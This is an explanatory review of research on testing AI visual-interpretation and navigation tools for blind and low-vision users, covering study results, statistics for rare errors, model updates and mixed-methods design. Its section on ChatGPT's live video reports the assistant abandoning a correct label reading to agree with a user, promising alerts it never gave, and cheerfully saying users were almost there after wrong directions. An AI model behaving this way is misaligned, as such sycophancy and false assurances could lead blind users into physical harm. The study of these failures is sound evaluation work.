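| | Touvigation | Doubao | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the person found the cup | 48 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Average time, counting failures as 240 seconds | 78 s | 170 s | 106 s |
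| Average time, successes only | 78 s | 123 s | 82 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 24.2 | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| "I felt safe while moving" (0 to 5) | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.12 |

Participants found the cup less often with Doubao than with no AI. That comparison isn't quite fair, because only the people searching without AI got a hint, such as that the cup was on a table. But the hint replaced information that Doubao should have been able to provide. In 12 of the 20 failures with Doubao, people ran out of time, and in the other 8 they chose the wrong object.

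The two rows for time show why it matters how researchers count failures. When people found the cup without AI, they were about as fast as with Touvigation. But nobody failed with Touvigation, which is a large advantage for someone looking for their medicine.

The perfect score comes from 48 attempts by 12 people, who all looked for the same kind of object in two rooms after a short lesson in clock directions. Even a tool that fails several times in a hundred could succeed 48 times in a row. The people who built the app also ran the test, and they acknowledge that moving objects, poor lighting, a changed layout or a slow network could make its guidance wrong.

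Wang and colleagues report how safe people felt, but not how often they bumped into things or how often the monitor stepped in. A collision count would also need careful interpretation, because participants moved at about 0.14 metres per second with Touvigation and 0.29 without AI, and slower walkers may hit fewer things whatever the quality of the guidance. One woman said she "dared to walk boldly" when the guidance kept matching what she found. That confidence is useful while the map is right, but it could make her less careful when the map is wrong, for example after someone moves a table.

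### Following AI instructions by hand

Assembly mistakes can also injure someone, sometimes much later, as when a badly assembled stool collapses. Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Instructions*, watched seven blind people use AI tools and the manufacturers' manuals to assemble two products and to operate and troubleshoot two others. None of the tasks carried a physical risk. Participants used their usual tools, mostly Be My AI and Seeing AI, and were given about four times as long as sighted members of the research team had needed.

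A step counted as correct only if the person did it without help from the researchers. Any mistake also made all the later steps count as wrong.

| Task | Average share of steps correct | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a ring light | 48% | 1 of 7 |
| Assemble part of a desk organiser | 11% | 0 of 7 |
| Set a lamp timer | 11% | 0 of 7 |
| Find out why the timer failed | 0% | 0 of 7 |
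| Test and set an alarm clock | 0% | 0 of 7 |
| Find out why the alarm failed | 0% | 0 of 7 |

One attempt in 42 succeeded, or 2.4 percent. The researchers write in their introduction that nobody completed a task, but their results include this success. The successful participant was a former carpenter, who also got three of the four steps right on the desk organiser, but his experience did not help with the timer or the clock. The strict scoring explains some of the zeros, since a person who got the first step wrong and the next five right would score nothing. But strict scoring often suits assembly, because a panel fitted backwards can spoil everything attached to it.

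The AI tools hallucinated in 64 percent of their replies. They described an AM/PM slider that the clock did not have, and told people to listen for a click that never came. Participants usually noticed when a reply no longer matched the step they were on, but they wasted time searching for parts that did not exist. With other products, a false cue like the click could be dangerous, because someone waiting for it might keep pushing until a part breaks. About 80 percent of replies relied on colours, printed labels or figures, even after participants had asked for something they could feel.

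Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the study can't show whether the AI made people more or less accurate than they would have been with only the manual. It does suggest that better instructions were possible. When participants asked for help, a researcher described each part by touch, gave one action at a time and explained how to check the result. People then needed nearly 80 percent fewer clarifications than they had with the AI tools.

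### Walking with a companion: ChatGPT's live video

Chang and colleagues accompanied eight people as they used ChatGPT's live video mode in two-hour sessions. The participants did nine tasks, four with objects and five that involved finding something or understanding a place. They looked for an umbrella in a room, for the stairs or lift on an unfamiliar floor, and for a sheltered bench outdoors. They could ask the researchers for help at any time. The researchers wanted to see how people used the tool, not to have them finish every task, so they describe the episodes they observed and give no success rate or count of interventions.

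ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, but the video showed none, and a blind person might have had to walk back to find that out. It told another that the lift should be behind the wooden door in front of her, and when she asked why, it said it had assumed so from typical building layouts. It also told people to turn around when they had already done so.

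ChatGPT's silences may have been more dangerous than its wrong directions, because a walker who has asked for warnings may take silence to mean that the path is clear. All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions or alerts, and none succeeded. One participant asked ChatGPT to tell her when there were obstacles in the way. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the label on a spice bottle. It said it would, but he turned the bottle all the way round without hearing anything. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before ChatGPT found it.

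ChatGPT's tendency to agree with the user could also make it abandon a correct answer. It correctly told one woman that the two spray bottles she was holding were both scented with ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether the scent was peppermint citrus, ChatGPT told her that the label read peppermint citrus and apologised for its earlier answer. The mistake was harmless, but someone who asks "There's no step here, is there?" could get the same kind of agreement.

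The app's cheerful tone added to the problem. After giving people wrong directions, the app told them they were almost there. One participant worried that a user might hear this while about to step off an edge. The app warned against using it for live navigation or for decisions that affect health or safety. But the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it, so a blind user could start walking without knowing it existed.

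Participants relied on skills they already had to stay safe. In corridors they seldom asked about obstacles that their canes would find. A woman with some sight in one eye couldn't see the glass doors that ChatGPT mentioned, so she asked it for another landmark. It told her to head for the bright area, and she reached the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in. One man insisted that such tools can only supplement a blind person's own mobility skills.

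A companion makes such trials possible, but participants may be bolder because someone will step in, or more careful because someone is watching. When the companion does step in, researchers don't learn what would have happened, but they can recover some of the information by recording each intervention, along with the tool's latest output and what the person was about to do.

### Months of use

The longest test among the systems that Zandi and colleagues compared lasted seven months. Twelve blind and visually impaired volunteers used camera glasses, linked to a phone, that gave guidance through sound and touch. The developers reported that users avoided 100 percent of collisions. Zandi and colleagues are wary of that figure and treat it as a result from controlled conditions, so it doesn't show that the volunteers went seven months without a collision.

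Studies of long-term use can show whether people keep a tool, learn where it fails, or begin to rely on it in places where they used to check with a cane. But like diary studies, they miss errors that the user doesn't notice, such as when the tool fails to detect a hole in the pavement and the user happens to step past it. Continuous video could capture some of these errors, but it would also record letters, bank details and passers-by who had not agreed to be filmed.

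### Why blindfolded stand-ins mislead

Zandi and colleagues compared 22 representative navigation systems. Only five had reports of tests with participants confirmed to be blind or low-vision. A sixth had a pilot with one person, whose sight the source did not describe. The reviewers found these reports through a keyword search, so they may have missed some.

The five studies had 82 participants, of whom 58 were blind or had low vision and 21 were sighted people wearing blindfolds. The other three took part in a four-person study with one visually impaired participant. Of the ten people who tested the sensor belt that missed a third of drop-offs, two were blind, three had low vision and five wore blindfolds.

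A blindfolded sighted person has had no time to learn to manage without sight. Wang and colleagues' participants found the cup in 85 percent of their attempts without AI by following walls, tracing the edges of furniture and sweeping surfaces by hand. Those who had been blind for many years could often turn a vague hint into a search plan. Blindfolded people would probably have done worse without AI. If they had found the cup only half the time, Touvigation's perfect score would have looked like an improvement of 50 percentage points instead of 15.

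Stand-ins can also make a good tool look bad. Many blind people listen to synthetic speech at speeds that a sighted person can't follow, so a blindfolded tester might miss instructions that an experienced screen reader user would catch. Blindfolds simulate low vision even less well, because most people with low vision would use the sight they have along with the tool.

Blindfolded colleagues are still useful for early checks, such as whether a belt's motors work or its battery lasts. They can also try prototypes that aren't yet safe enough for blind volunteers. But their collision counts and workload scores only show how the tool works for people who would never use it.

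## What can a small study say about rare errors and newer models?

Many tests of AI tools with blind people involve a dozen participants or a few hundred answers. If nobody gets hurt and no answer is dangerous, researchers can calculate how high the risk could still be, but they can't conclude that the tool is safe.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that each trial has the same chance p of ending in an accident, and that no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without an accident is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on the accident rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

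(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a study would find no errors less than one time in 20. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for early trials of medical treatments. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a shortcut, 3/n, for more than 30 patients. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

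If 12 blind people try a navigation aid and nobody gets hurt, the upper limit on the injury rate is 22 percent at 95 percent confidence. The true rate may be zero, but a tool that injured one tester in five would still have about a 7 percent chance of injuring nobody in a 12-person test.

| Trials without an event | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 549 | 0.54% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
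| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Touvigation had a perfect record over 48 attempts. People asked VisionPal 549 answerable questions, and it misread some dosages. Even if it had given no dangerous answers to those questions, someone who asked it a question every day might still get two dangerous answers a year. Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no errors.

Small studies can still rule out common harms. In Carter and Woolson's example, up to 31 percent of patients permanently lose some hearing after a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin. If seven patients also get a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. Similarly, a sensor belt that detected eight drop-offs in a row would very probably be better than the one that missed a third of drop-offs.

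Whether a study records any harm also depends on how hard researchers looked for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many people took part and for how long. If a companion catches a participant's arm at the top of the stairs, the study records no fall, so the 3/n rule is more informative when researchers apply it to such interventions than to injuries. The 22 percent limit is per participant for one test session, but a year of daily walks contains far more chances to fall.

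### Answers from the same person

The formula assumes independent trials, but answers from one person resemble each other. Someone who photographs labels in the same dim kitchen with the same unsteady hand will tend to get several bad readings or none. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (identical). According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, ρ usually lies between 0 and 0.20, though it varies widely.

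VisionPal's 549 answers came from 20 people, an average (m) of about 27.5 each. If the correlation between answers from the same person (ρ) is 0.1, the sample size is divided by 1 + 26.5 × 0.1, or about 3.6, which gives an effective sample of about 151 answers. If none of the answers were dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers would be about 2 percent, nearly four times the limit for independent answers.

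| Correlation (ρ) | Effective sample | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 549 | 0.54% |
| 0.05 | 236 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 151 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 87 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case shown in the last row, where a second answer from the same person adds no information.

Uneven participation shrinks the effective sample further. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted between 6 and 65 questions per person, including unanswerable ones. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a stroke study, uses a version of the formula that allows for clusters of different sizes. If the answerable questions were spread as unevenly as the full set, that version gives an effective sample of about 124 and a limit of 2.4 percent.

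Longer diaries have diminishing returns. With ρ at 0.1, 20 people can never supply more than 20 / 0.1 = 200 effective trials, however many questions they ask, so the limit can't fall below 1.5 percent. Recruiting 200 people for a day each would lower the limit further than following 20 people for a year.

The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption, since the VisionPal researchers did not publish errors by participant. Researchers also can't estimate ρ for dangerous answers from a study that had none, because there is nothing to correlate. They could estimate it from more common mistakes, but they would have to assume that dangerous answers are correlated to a similar degree. Standard error bars also fail when every answer passes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for related questions, but in this case they would be zero. *Don't Use the CLT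 in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such methods for samples below a few hundred, and for related questions it uses a Bayesian model that estimates the rate and the differences between groups together.

### More photos of the same kind

A larger audit narrows the limit on the error rate only for the kinds of photos and questions it includes. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test by Granquist and colleagues, in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reader, correctly identified every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13 percent of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Checking 10,000 magazine pages without finding an error would therefore not show how often these tools misread pill bottles.

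Garg and colleagues checked 1,859 photos, which is a large number for a hand-coded audit. They left out currency, clothing, books, printed papers and any photo with more than one product, so their results don't cover scenes like a crowded pantry shelf.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes comparing two settings on five points before applying a result from one to the other: the system, the people, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Suppose a beginner wants to know how often Be My AI will mislead her, and finds VisionPal's figure of 22 percent. VisionPal had different instructions, experienced users, a warning about critical decisions and a 2024 model, and the researchers counted false answers rather than people misled. Because the two settings differ on all five points, the figure gives her a reason to be careful but not an estimate of her risk.

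### Weighing errors by severity

An audit that counts every error equally gives the wrong flavour of soup the same weight as the wrong medication dose. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, which multiplies the chance that the system fails and causes harm by the average severity of that harm. Srivastava has not tested the method in practice.

The severity of a mistake can depend on its direction. An app identified a can of pears as peaches for one of Garg and colleagues' respondents. That mistake would only keep someone with a peach allergy from eating the pears, but mistaking peaches for pears could put them in hospital.

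Weighting errors by severity can reverse a comparison between tools. In this hypothetical example, each app answers 1,000 questions, and the auditors decide that a dangerous error is 200 times as bad as a minor one.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 80 | 30 |
| Dangerous errors | 0 | 1 |
| All errors | 80 | 31 |
| Weighted total | 80 | 230 |

App B makes fewer errors but has the worse weighted total, entirely because of one answer. App A made no errors of that kind, but this result is also compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would raise its expected total to 680. Most of the weighted score depends on the errors that the auditors measured least precisely, so they can't say with confidence which app is safer.

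Srivastava's method avoids a single score. For a harm with no natural unit, such as lost dignity, it estimates the chance that the harm reaches a stated level of seriousness instead of averaging invented numbers. An audit of a label reader could likewise report dangerous errors separately, with the upper limit on their rate.

Testing risky questions separately takes far fewer trials than testing randomly chosen ones. Suppose that 2 percent of users' questions are about medicine labels, and that an app reads 300 such labels without a dangerous error. The upper limit on the dangerous error rate for those questions is then 1 percent, so they add at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 dangerous answer in 5,000, to the app's overall rate. Showing the same limit with randomly chosen questions would take about 15,000 answers. Separate testing works only if the 300 labels resemble the ones people photograph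 at home, including blurry ones.

### Risks that careful users hide

A tool looks safer in a diary study when participants avoid risky uses. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 39 of 86 respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely only on AI to read a medication label, compared with 59 for a food label. When safety mattered most, 46 leaned towards sighted help. Some used ScripTalk, which reads a radio tag on the medicine package. One survey respondent told Hanuschock and Silverman that they would no longer use AI for tasks like reading medication labels after it told them to chew four tablets of a cream. The respondent's later use would therefore add no errors of that kind to a study's count.

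Warning VisionPal's users about critical decisions may have had the same effect. The researchers also suspect that people behaved differently because they knew the researchers would see their photos.

A small study can miss a serious fault if cautious users rarely ask the questions that expose it. Suppose an app gives dangerous answers to 5 percent of medicine questions and to no others. If one question in 100 is about medicine, the overall rate is 0.05 percent, and a study of 549 independent answers has about a 76 percent chance of finding no dangerous answers. If users come to trust the app and one question in ten is about medicine, the overall rate rises to 0.5 percent, although the app has not changed.

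### What survives a model update

Studies of these tools usually come out after the models they use are out of date. VisionPal used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the full study appeared in February 2026. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one scene, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly described a chair as occupied and said that no others were free.

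A new model is still worth testing for false reports that a chair is occupied, but an old model's error rate can't be used to predict how often the new one will make that mistake.

| Part of an old study | Use with a new model |
|---|---|
| Photos and questions | Reusable, unless the new model trained on them |
| Correct answers and scoring rules | Reusable, with new categories for new kinds of error |
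| Kinds of failure | A list of things to test, some of which may have gone |
| What users can check by touch | Mostly still true, since cans of cola feel the same |
| Error rates, trust ratings and the share of errors people catch | Measure again |

The share of errors that people catch belongs in the last row because it depends on what kinds of errors the model makes. A better model may make fewer absurd mistakes, so most of its remaining mistakes would be plausible and harder to notice.

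Rates can change quickly, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol on Braille. GPT-5 scored 42, 71 and 65 percent on three groups of tasks in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a fixed test of common weaknesses in AI models, and GPT-5.5 scored 56, 85 and 84 percent. Scores did not rise with every release, since GPT-5.4 had scored 58 percent on the first group.

Average scores can also hide losses on individual questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. To check for false changes, they shuffled the model labels and reran the analysis 1,000 times, and at least 95% of the reruns had none.

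| Upgrade | Questions | Average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
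| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

None of these questions involved a photo, so the percentages don't apply to label reading. The last drop came almost entirely from formatting, and it disappeared when the researchers scored the answers more loosely. But if image tasks behave similarly, an update could improve a blind user's app in general while making it fail on the oven dial she reads every night.

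Updates can also make what users have learned about a tool out of date. Someone who knows that an app misreads colourful packaging but handles letters well can judge when to trust it, until the maker changes the model. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) gives a very small example from another field. Google's Gemini classified 7 of 12 school mathematics tasks correctly before an update and 7 after it, but three of the tasks it had got right were now wrong, and three others were now right. A user who had memorised which tasks it got wrong would have been mistaken about half of them after the update.

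### Testing again

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises evaluators to fix the model version, keep the settings constant and run each case several times, because the same input can produce different outputs. Fixing the version makes a study repeatable, as with VisionPal's dated copy of GPT-4o, but people at home get whichever version the app's maker has installed.

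Running each test once is a poor way to compare model versions. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller open models in which testing each question once missed 42 percent of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25 percent of the unchanged questions as changed. Garg and colleagues collected one caption per photo from each model. Collecting ten per photo would produce 18,590 captions for a single new model, two and a half times as many as they coded by hand for all four models.

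An AI judge would be cheaper, but Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, the most accurate judge they tested, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 66 percent of answers. When they planted two errors in an answer, it found both 21 percent of the time. An auditor who relied on it might mistake its inconsistency for a change in the app.

Testing more accurate models also requires larger test sets. GPT-4.1 made 284 errors on the 1,130 poor photos, enough to estimate the separate effects of blur and framing. A model that failed on one poor photo in 200 would make about six errors, too few to determine what caused them.

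Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. For a visual interpretation tool, a new model would invalidate the accuracy results but not a test of whether screen readers can read the app's safety warning. Redesigning the warning screen would invalidate only that test.

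### Learning from incidents

Reports from users could reveal errors too rare for any study to find. A popular app can answer 30,000 questions in a day, and no research team will run that many supervised trials with blind participants. The closest evidence here comes from Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, in which 61 blind and low-vision users said an AI mistake had hurt them. But a survey collects these cases long after the event, usually without the photo or the app's version. The survey report's recommendations to developers cover accuracy, testing by disabled people and privacy, but not a way for users to report harmful errors.

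*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance on drug safety advises against calculating how common a side effect is from the number of voluntary reports. If the side effect never appeared in the trials, companies estimate its frequency as 3/n, where n is the number of people in the trials. This estimate can make the side effect look more common than it is.

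Blind users' reports need the same caution. A rise in complaints after an update could mean that the model got worse, that more people are using it, or that the report button is easier to find. Few complaints could mean that the model made few errors or that users noticed few of them.

One good report can prove that a dangerous error is possible. A useful report includes the photo, the question, the answer, the app version and what happened next. The photo may reveal a prescription or a bank statement to the company, so users need to be able to crop it or describe it instead. Srivastava's method turns each incident into new test cases and withdraws any evidence that the incident contradicts. After a report of a misread pill bottle, the maker could photograph the same bottle at many angles, test each photo repeatedly, and rerun the whole set whenever the model changes.

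## How can ratings, interviews and audits be combined in one study?

Researchers can find out how often users believe a tool's mistakes by comparing each user's rating of an answer with a check of that answer's accuracy. When OpenAI and Be My Eyes tested Be My AI in 2023, they had many user reports but published no such comparison.

### The Be My Eyes pilot

Be My Eyes' tool, then called the Virtual Volunteer, ran on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could take images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision users tested it from March to early August 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day.

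Testers reported hallucinations and other errors, some of them stated confidently. One said that the app "very confidently told me there was an item on a menu" that wasn't there. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the app to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street. Users could also switch from the AI to a human volunteer, who could check its answers.

At that scale, testers probably met some errors too rare for a supervised study to find, but the developers could learn only about the ones that someone recognised and reported. OpenAI wrote that hallucinations became noticeably rarer and less severe during the pilot, but it gave no rates. Some of that change may have come from testers learning to take better photos, or from differences between the first 200 testers and the 16,000 later ones. Running the same photos through each version would have shown how much the model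 itself had improved.

OpenAI's own measurements covered other risks, such as whether the model would identify strangers or solve CAPTCHAs. The model refused to identify people more than 98 percent of the time, which OpenAI counted as a success. OpenAI also made it refuse most questions about traits such as race and gender. Meanwhile, testers kept asking for descriptions of people's faces, including their own. OpenAI said it was working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

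### Three designs

Researchers who combine numbers with interviews or other verbal evidence call this mixed-methods research. Fetters, Curry and Creswell (2013), in *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs*, describe three basic designs for it in health research. Each can be adapted to AI tools:

| Design | What the team does | What it is for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log each use (convergent) | Collects a rating and a photo from the same use, then audits the answer | Measuring how often people trust wrong answers | Covers only what participants choose to photograph |
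| Survey first (exploratory sequential) | Asks users about their needs and problems, then builds an audit around them | Choosing what to test | Users can't report errors they missed |
| Audit first (explanatory sequential) | Finds errors, then interviews the people who received them | Learning why people believed or caught an error | People forget, or see the error as obvious afterwards |

VisionPal's diary study logged each use. A team can analyse such data in a matrix with one row per case and a column for each kind of evidence, as *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain, Murphy and Nicholl, 2010) recommends. For an AI tool, each row should be one answer rather than one person, because a row for a person might show that her average trust was four out of five and the tool's accuracy was 75 percent, without showing whether she trusted the wrong answers.

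Karamolegkou and colleagues used a survey to choose what to test. A team that does this should ask people what they use the tool for and what depends on its answers, as well as what goes wrong. If users complain about long descriptions but have never noticed a misread dosage, an audit based only on their complaints would leave out dosages.

When an audit comes before interviews, its results can determine whom to interview. *Implementing traumatic brain injury screening in behavioral health treatment settings* used numerical results to choose interviewees and write the interview questions. Fetters and colleagues describe a study of heart attack care that interviewed 158 staff at 11 hospitals whose death rates were in the best or worst 5 percent. A team testing a label reader could similarly interview the participants who caught the most errors and those who caught the fewest. It would need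 photos from people it can still contact, so old public datasets are unsuitable.

A study can use interviews both before and after a questionnaire. O'Cathain and colleagues describe a study of a new emergency service for opening blocked heart arteries. Researchers interviewed 16 patients and carers, used the interviews to write a questionnaire for 595 patients and 418 carers, and then interviewed 17 patients who were unhappy with their aftercare. In the questionnaire, carers of patients in the new service were more likely than other carers to rate hospital visits as inconvenient, but in the interviews they gave this little weight because the treatment had saved a relative's life.

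### From recruitment to interview

The following protocol is one way to combine the three designs. It starts with a survey, logs each use for two weeks, and ends with an audit and interviews.

The team recruits blind and low-vision people, including beginners, through more than one organisation. The recruitment survey asks what they would use the tool for. Before anyone sees data, the team and its blind and low-vision advisers write down the scoring categories, the rating that counts as "high trust", and the entries that need an urgent check. They also estimate how many answers they need. If the tool is wrong a quarter of the time, 200 answers should contain about 50 errors, but if it is wrong 5 percent of the time, the team needs about 1,000 answers to get the same number.

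The team tells participants at the start that they shouldn't base decisions about medicine, allergies or traffic on the tool alone. This warning will make some people avoid the riskiest uses, so the team can add a supervised session with empty medicine boxes, where participants can ask the tool about dosages without danger of taking the wrong one.

In a combined study, the app stores the photo, question, answer and model version for each use. Participants rate each answer instead of the whole conversation, and say what they did next, such as acting on the answer or asking someone. The researchers also audit unrated answers, because people may skip the rating when something goes wrong. One participant in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study left 33 of 62 uses unrated.

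To prevent the ratings from influencing the audit, the team limits what each person sees:

| Role | Sees | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | Photos, questions and answers as they arrive | Nothing is hidden, but this person does no coding |
| Coder | The photo and question, then the tool's answer | Ratings, comments and names |
| Interviewer | The entry, rating and comments | The coders' verdict, until the last part of the interview |

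In blind coding, coders can't see the ratings. They write down the correct answer before they read the tool's, and two of them score a shared sample so the team can calculate their agreement (kappa). Hiding the comments matters just as much, since a comment such as "useless, my wife says it's beans" reveals both the rating and the supposed correct answer. Alwashmi, Hawboldt and colleagues (2019), in *The Iterative Convergent Design for Mobile Health Usability Testing*, recommend analysing the two kinds of evidence separately when blinding matters, then combining them. With an early prototype and a handful of users, they prefer to analyse both together as they come in, to find the worst problems quickly.

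The interviewer asks about some right answers as well as wrong ones, so that being asked about an answer doesn't suggest it was wrong. The app replays the question and answer to refresh the participant's memory. Alwashmi and colleagues suggest matching interview questions to the ratings, for example "You gave this answer four for trust. Why four?" The interviewer then asks what the participant did with the answer, and reveals the coders' verdict only afterwards, because someone who already knows that the tool misread a label may falsely remember having doubted it.

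### Telling participants about dangerous answers

Someone has to check medicine and food entries while the study is running. If the team doesn't find a misread dosage until it codes the data a month later, the participant may have been taking the wrong dose for weeks.

Researchers who study suicide risk have worked out rules for a similar problem, because their participants report how they feel by phone during the day. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, 24 experts discussed when a research team should step in. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports that about 94 percent agreed the team should contact a participant directly after a high-risk response. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* found that teams in this field often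 review responses at least once a day, and that some use software that alerts staff.

A daily check is too slow for medicine, since someone may photograph a box of tablets and take them five minutes later. The app should therefore respond first when a question or photo seems to involve medicine or an allergy. It can advise the user to ask a pharmacist or a sighted person before acting on the answer. A staff member can then check these entries within an hour during the day, and the remaining food entries by evening. These times are only suggestions, and a team with fewer staff might have to exclude medicine from the study.

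Participants also need to know when nobody is checking. Otherwise, they may assume an answer was right because nobody phoned them, and the safety check would make them less careful.

Each correction also affects the study's results. A woman who learns that the app misread her tablets will probably trust its next answer less. The app should save her rating before anyone calls her, and the team should record the time of the call so it can analyse her earlier and later ratings separately.

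### Protecting private photos

Photos for these studies often contain private information. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024) cites a study of more than 40,000 images from the VizWiz app, in which over 10 percent showed something private. A blind person photographing a tin may not know that a bank statement is next to it.

Software can't reliably remove private information from photos. *BIV-Priv-Seg* tested AI models on 1,028 photos taken by people with visual impairments. The photos showed kinds of objects that are usually private, but without the photographers' own details. The models had most trouble with objects that were small, inconspicuous or had no text on them, and with recognising when a photo contained nothing private. A person therefore has to check the software's edits. They should also make sure that it hasn't removed evidence the study needs, since hiding a whole pharmacy label would remove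 the dosage along with the patient's name.

The people who run a dataset usually do this checking without involving blind contributors, as *AccessShare* (2024) points out. The paper proposes ways for blind contributors to inspect and control their own data. In a diary study, a staff member could describe everything visible in a photo, including the background, before asking whether the team may keep it. Permission to use a photo in the audit shouldn't include permission to publish it. Participants should be able to delete their photos at any time during the study, and the team should encrypt the photos and store them separately from people's names.

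### What an average rating hides

In this invented example, 20 people log 200 answers. The coders find 150 correct and 50 wrong. The team counts a trust rating of four or five out of five as high.

| | High trust | Lower trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Two percentages matter most for safety:

wrong answers that people trusted = 30 / 50 = 60%

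trusted answers that were wrong = 30 / 150 = 20%

The 60 percent figure shows how many of the tool's mistakes got past its users. The 20 percent figure is the chance that an answer is wrong when the user feels sure of it. If every high-trust answer got a four and every other answer got a two, the average rating would be (150 × 4 + 50 × 2) / 200 = 3.5. Two other apps could have the same average and the same accuracy:

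| | App in the example | App whose errors users always doubt | App whose errors users always trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Wrong answers that people trusted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Trusted answers that were wrong | 30 of 150 (20%) | 0 of 150 (0%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |

Nobody could tell these apps apart from an average rating and an accuracy score, even though one is much safer than the others.

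The two percentages can also change separately. If an update raised the number of correct answers to 190 out of 200, and users still trusted 80 percent of the correct answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, they would trust 152 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. Only about 4 percent of the answers they trusted would be wrong, but they would be no better at noticing a mistake.

With only 50 wrong answers, the 60 percent figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true margin is wider because participants each supplied several answers. Lower trust doesn't prove that someone noticed an error, so participants also record in the log what they did next.

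### Joint displays

A joint display is a table that sets interview themes beside numerical results and adds a column for what they mean together. This one divides the 200 invented answers by type of use:

| Use | Audit | High trust | Interview theme | Combined reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading labels | 30 of 80 wrong | 65 of 80, including 21 wrong answers | The voice sounds sure, and there is nothing to compare it with | Liked but inaccurate |
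| Choosing clothes | 5 of 60 wrong | 56 of 60, including 4 wrong answers | Relatives often comment on the outfit | Trust is mostly deserved |
| Finding objects | 15 of 60 wrong | 29 of 60, including 5 wrong answers | "Top left" is no help without a starting point | Often accurate but disliked |

*Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Results in Health Science Mixed Methods Research* (2015) examined 19 published joint displays, which present the two kinds of results together. The most common types were side-by-side comparisons and tables that broke down statistics by theme. Many researchers still don't use joint displays. *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors*, a 2026 review, found only three studies that did.

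A team can draw up the table before collecting any data. *Missed opportunities in mixed methods EdTech research?* explains that researchers also use joint displays to plan data collection. If no interview question could fill the cell beside "Reading labels", the team can add one while participants are still available.

### How to read disagreements

O'Cathain and colleagues point out that a disagreement between methods doesn't mean the study is faulty. They also recommend looking for silence, where a finding appears in one kind of evidence but not in the other. If the coders found 30 misread labels and no interviewee mentioned one before hearing the verdicts, users probably missed the errors.

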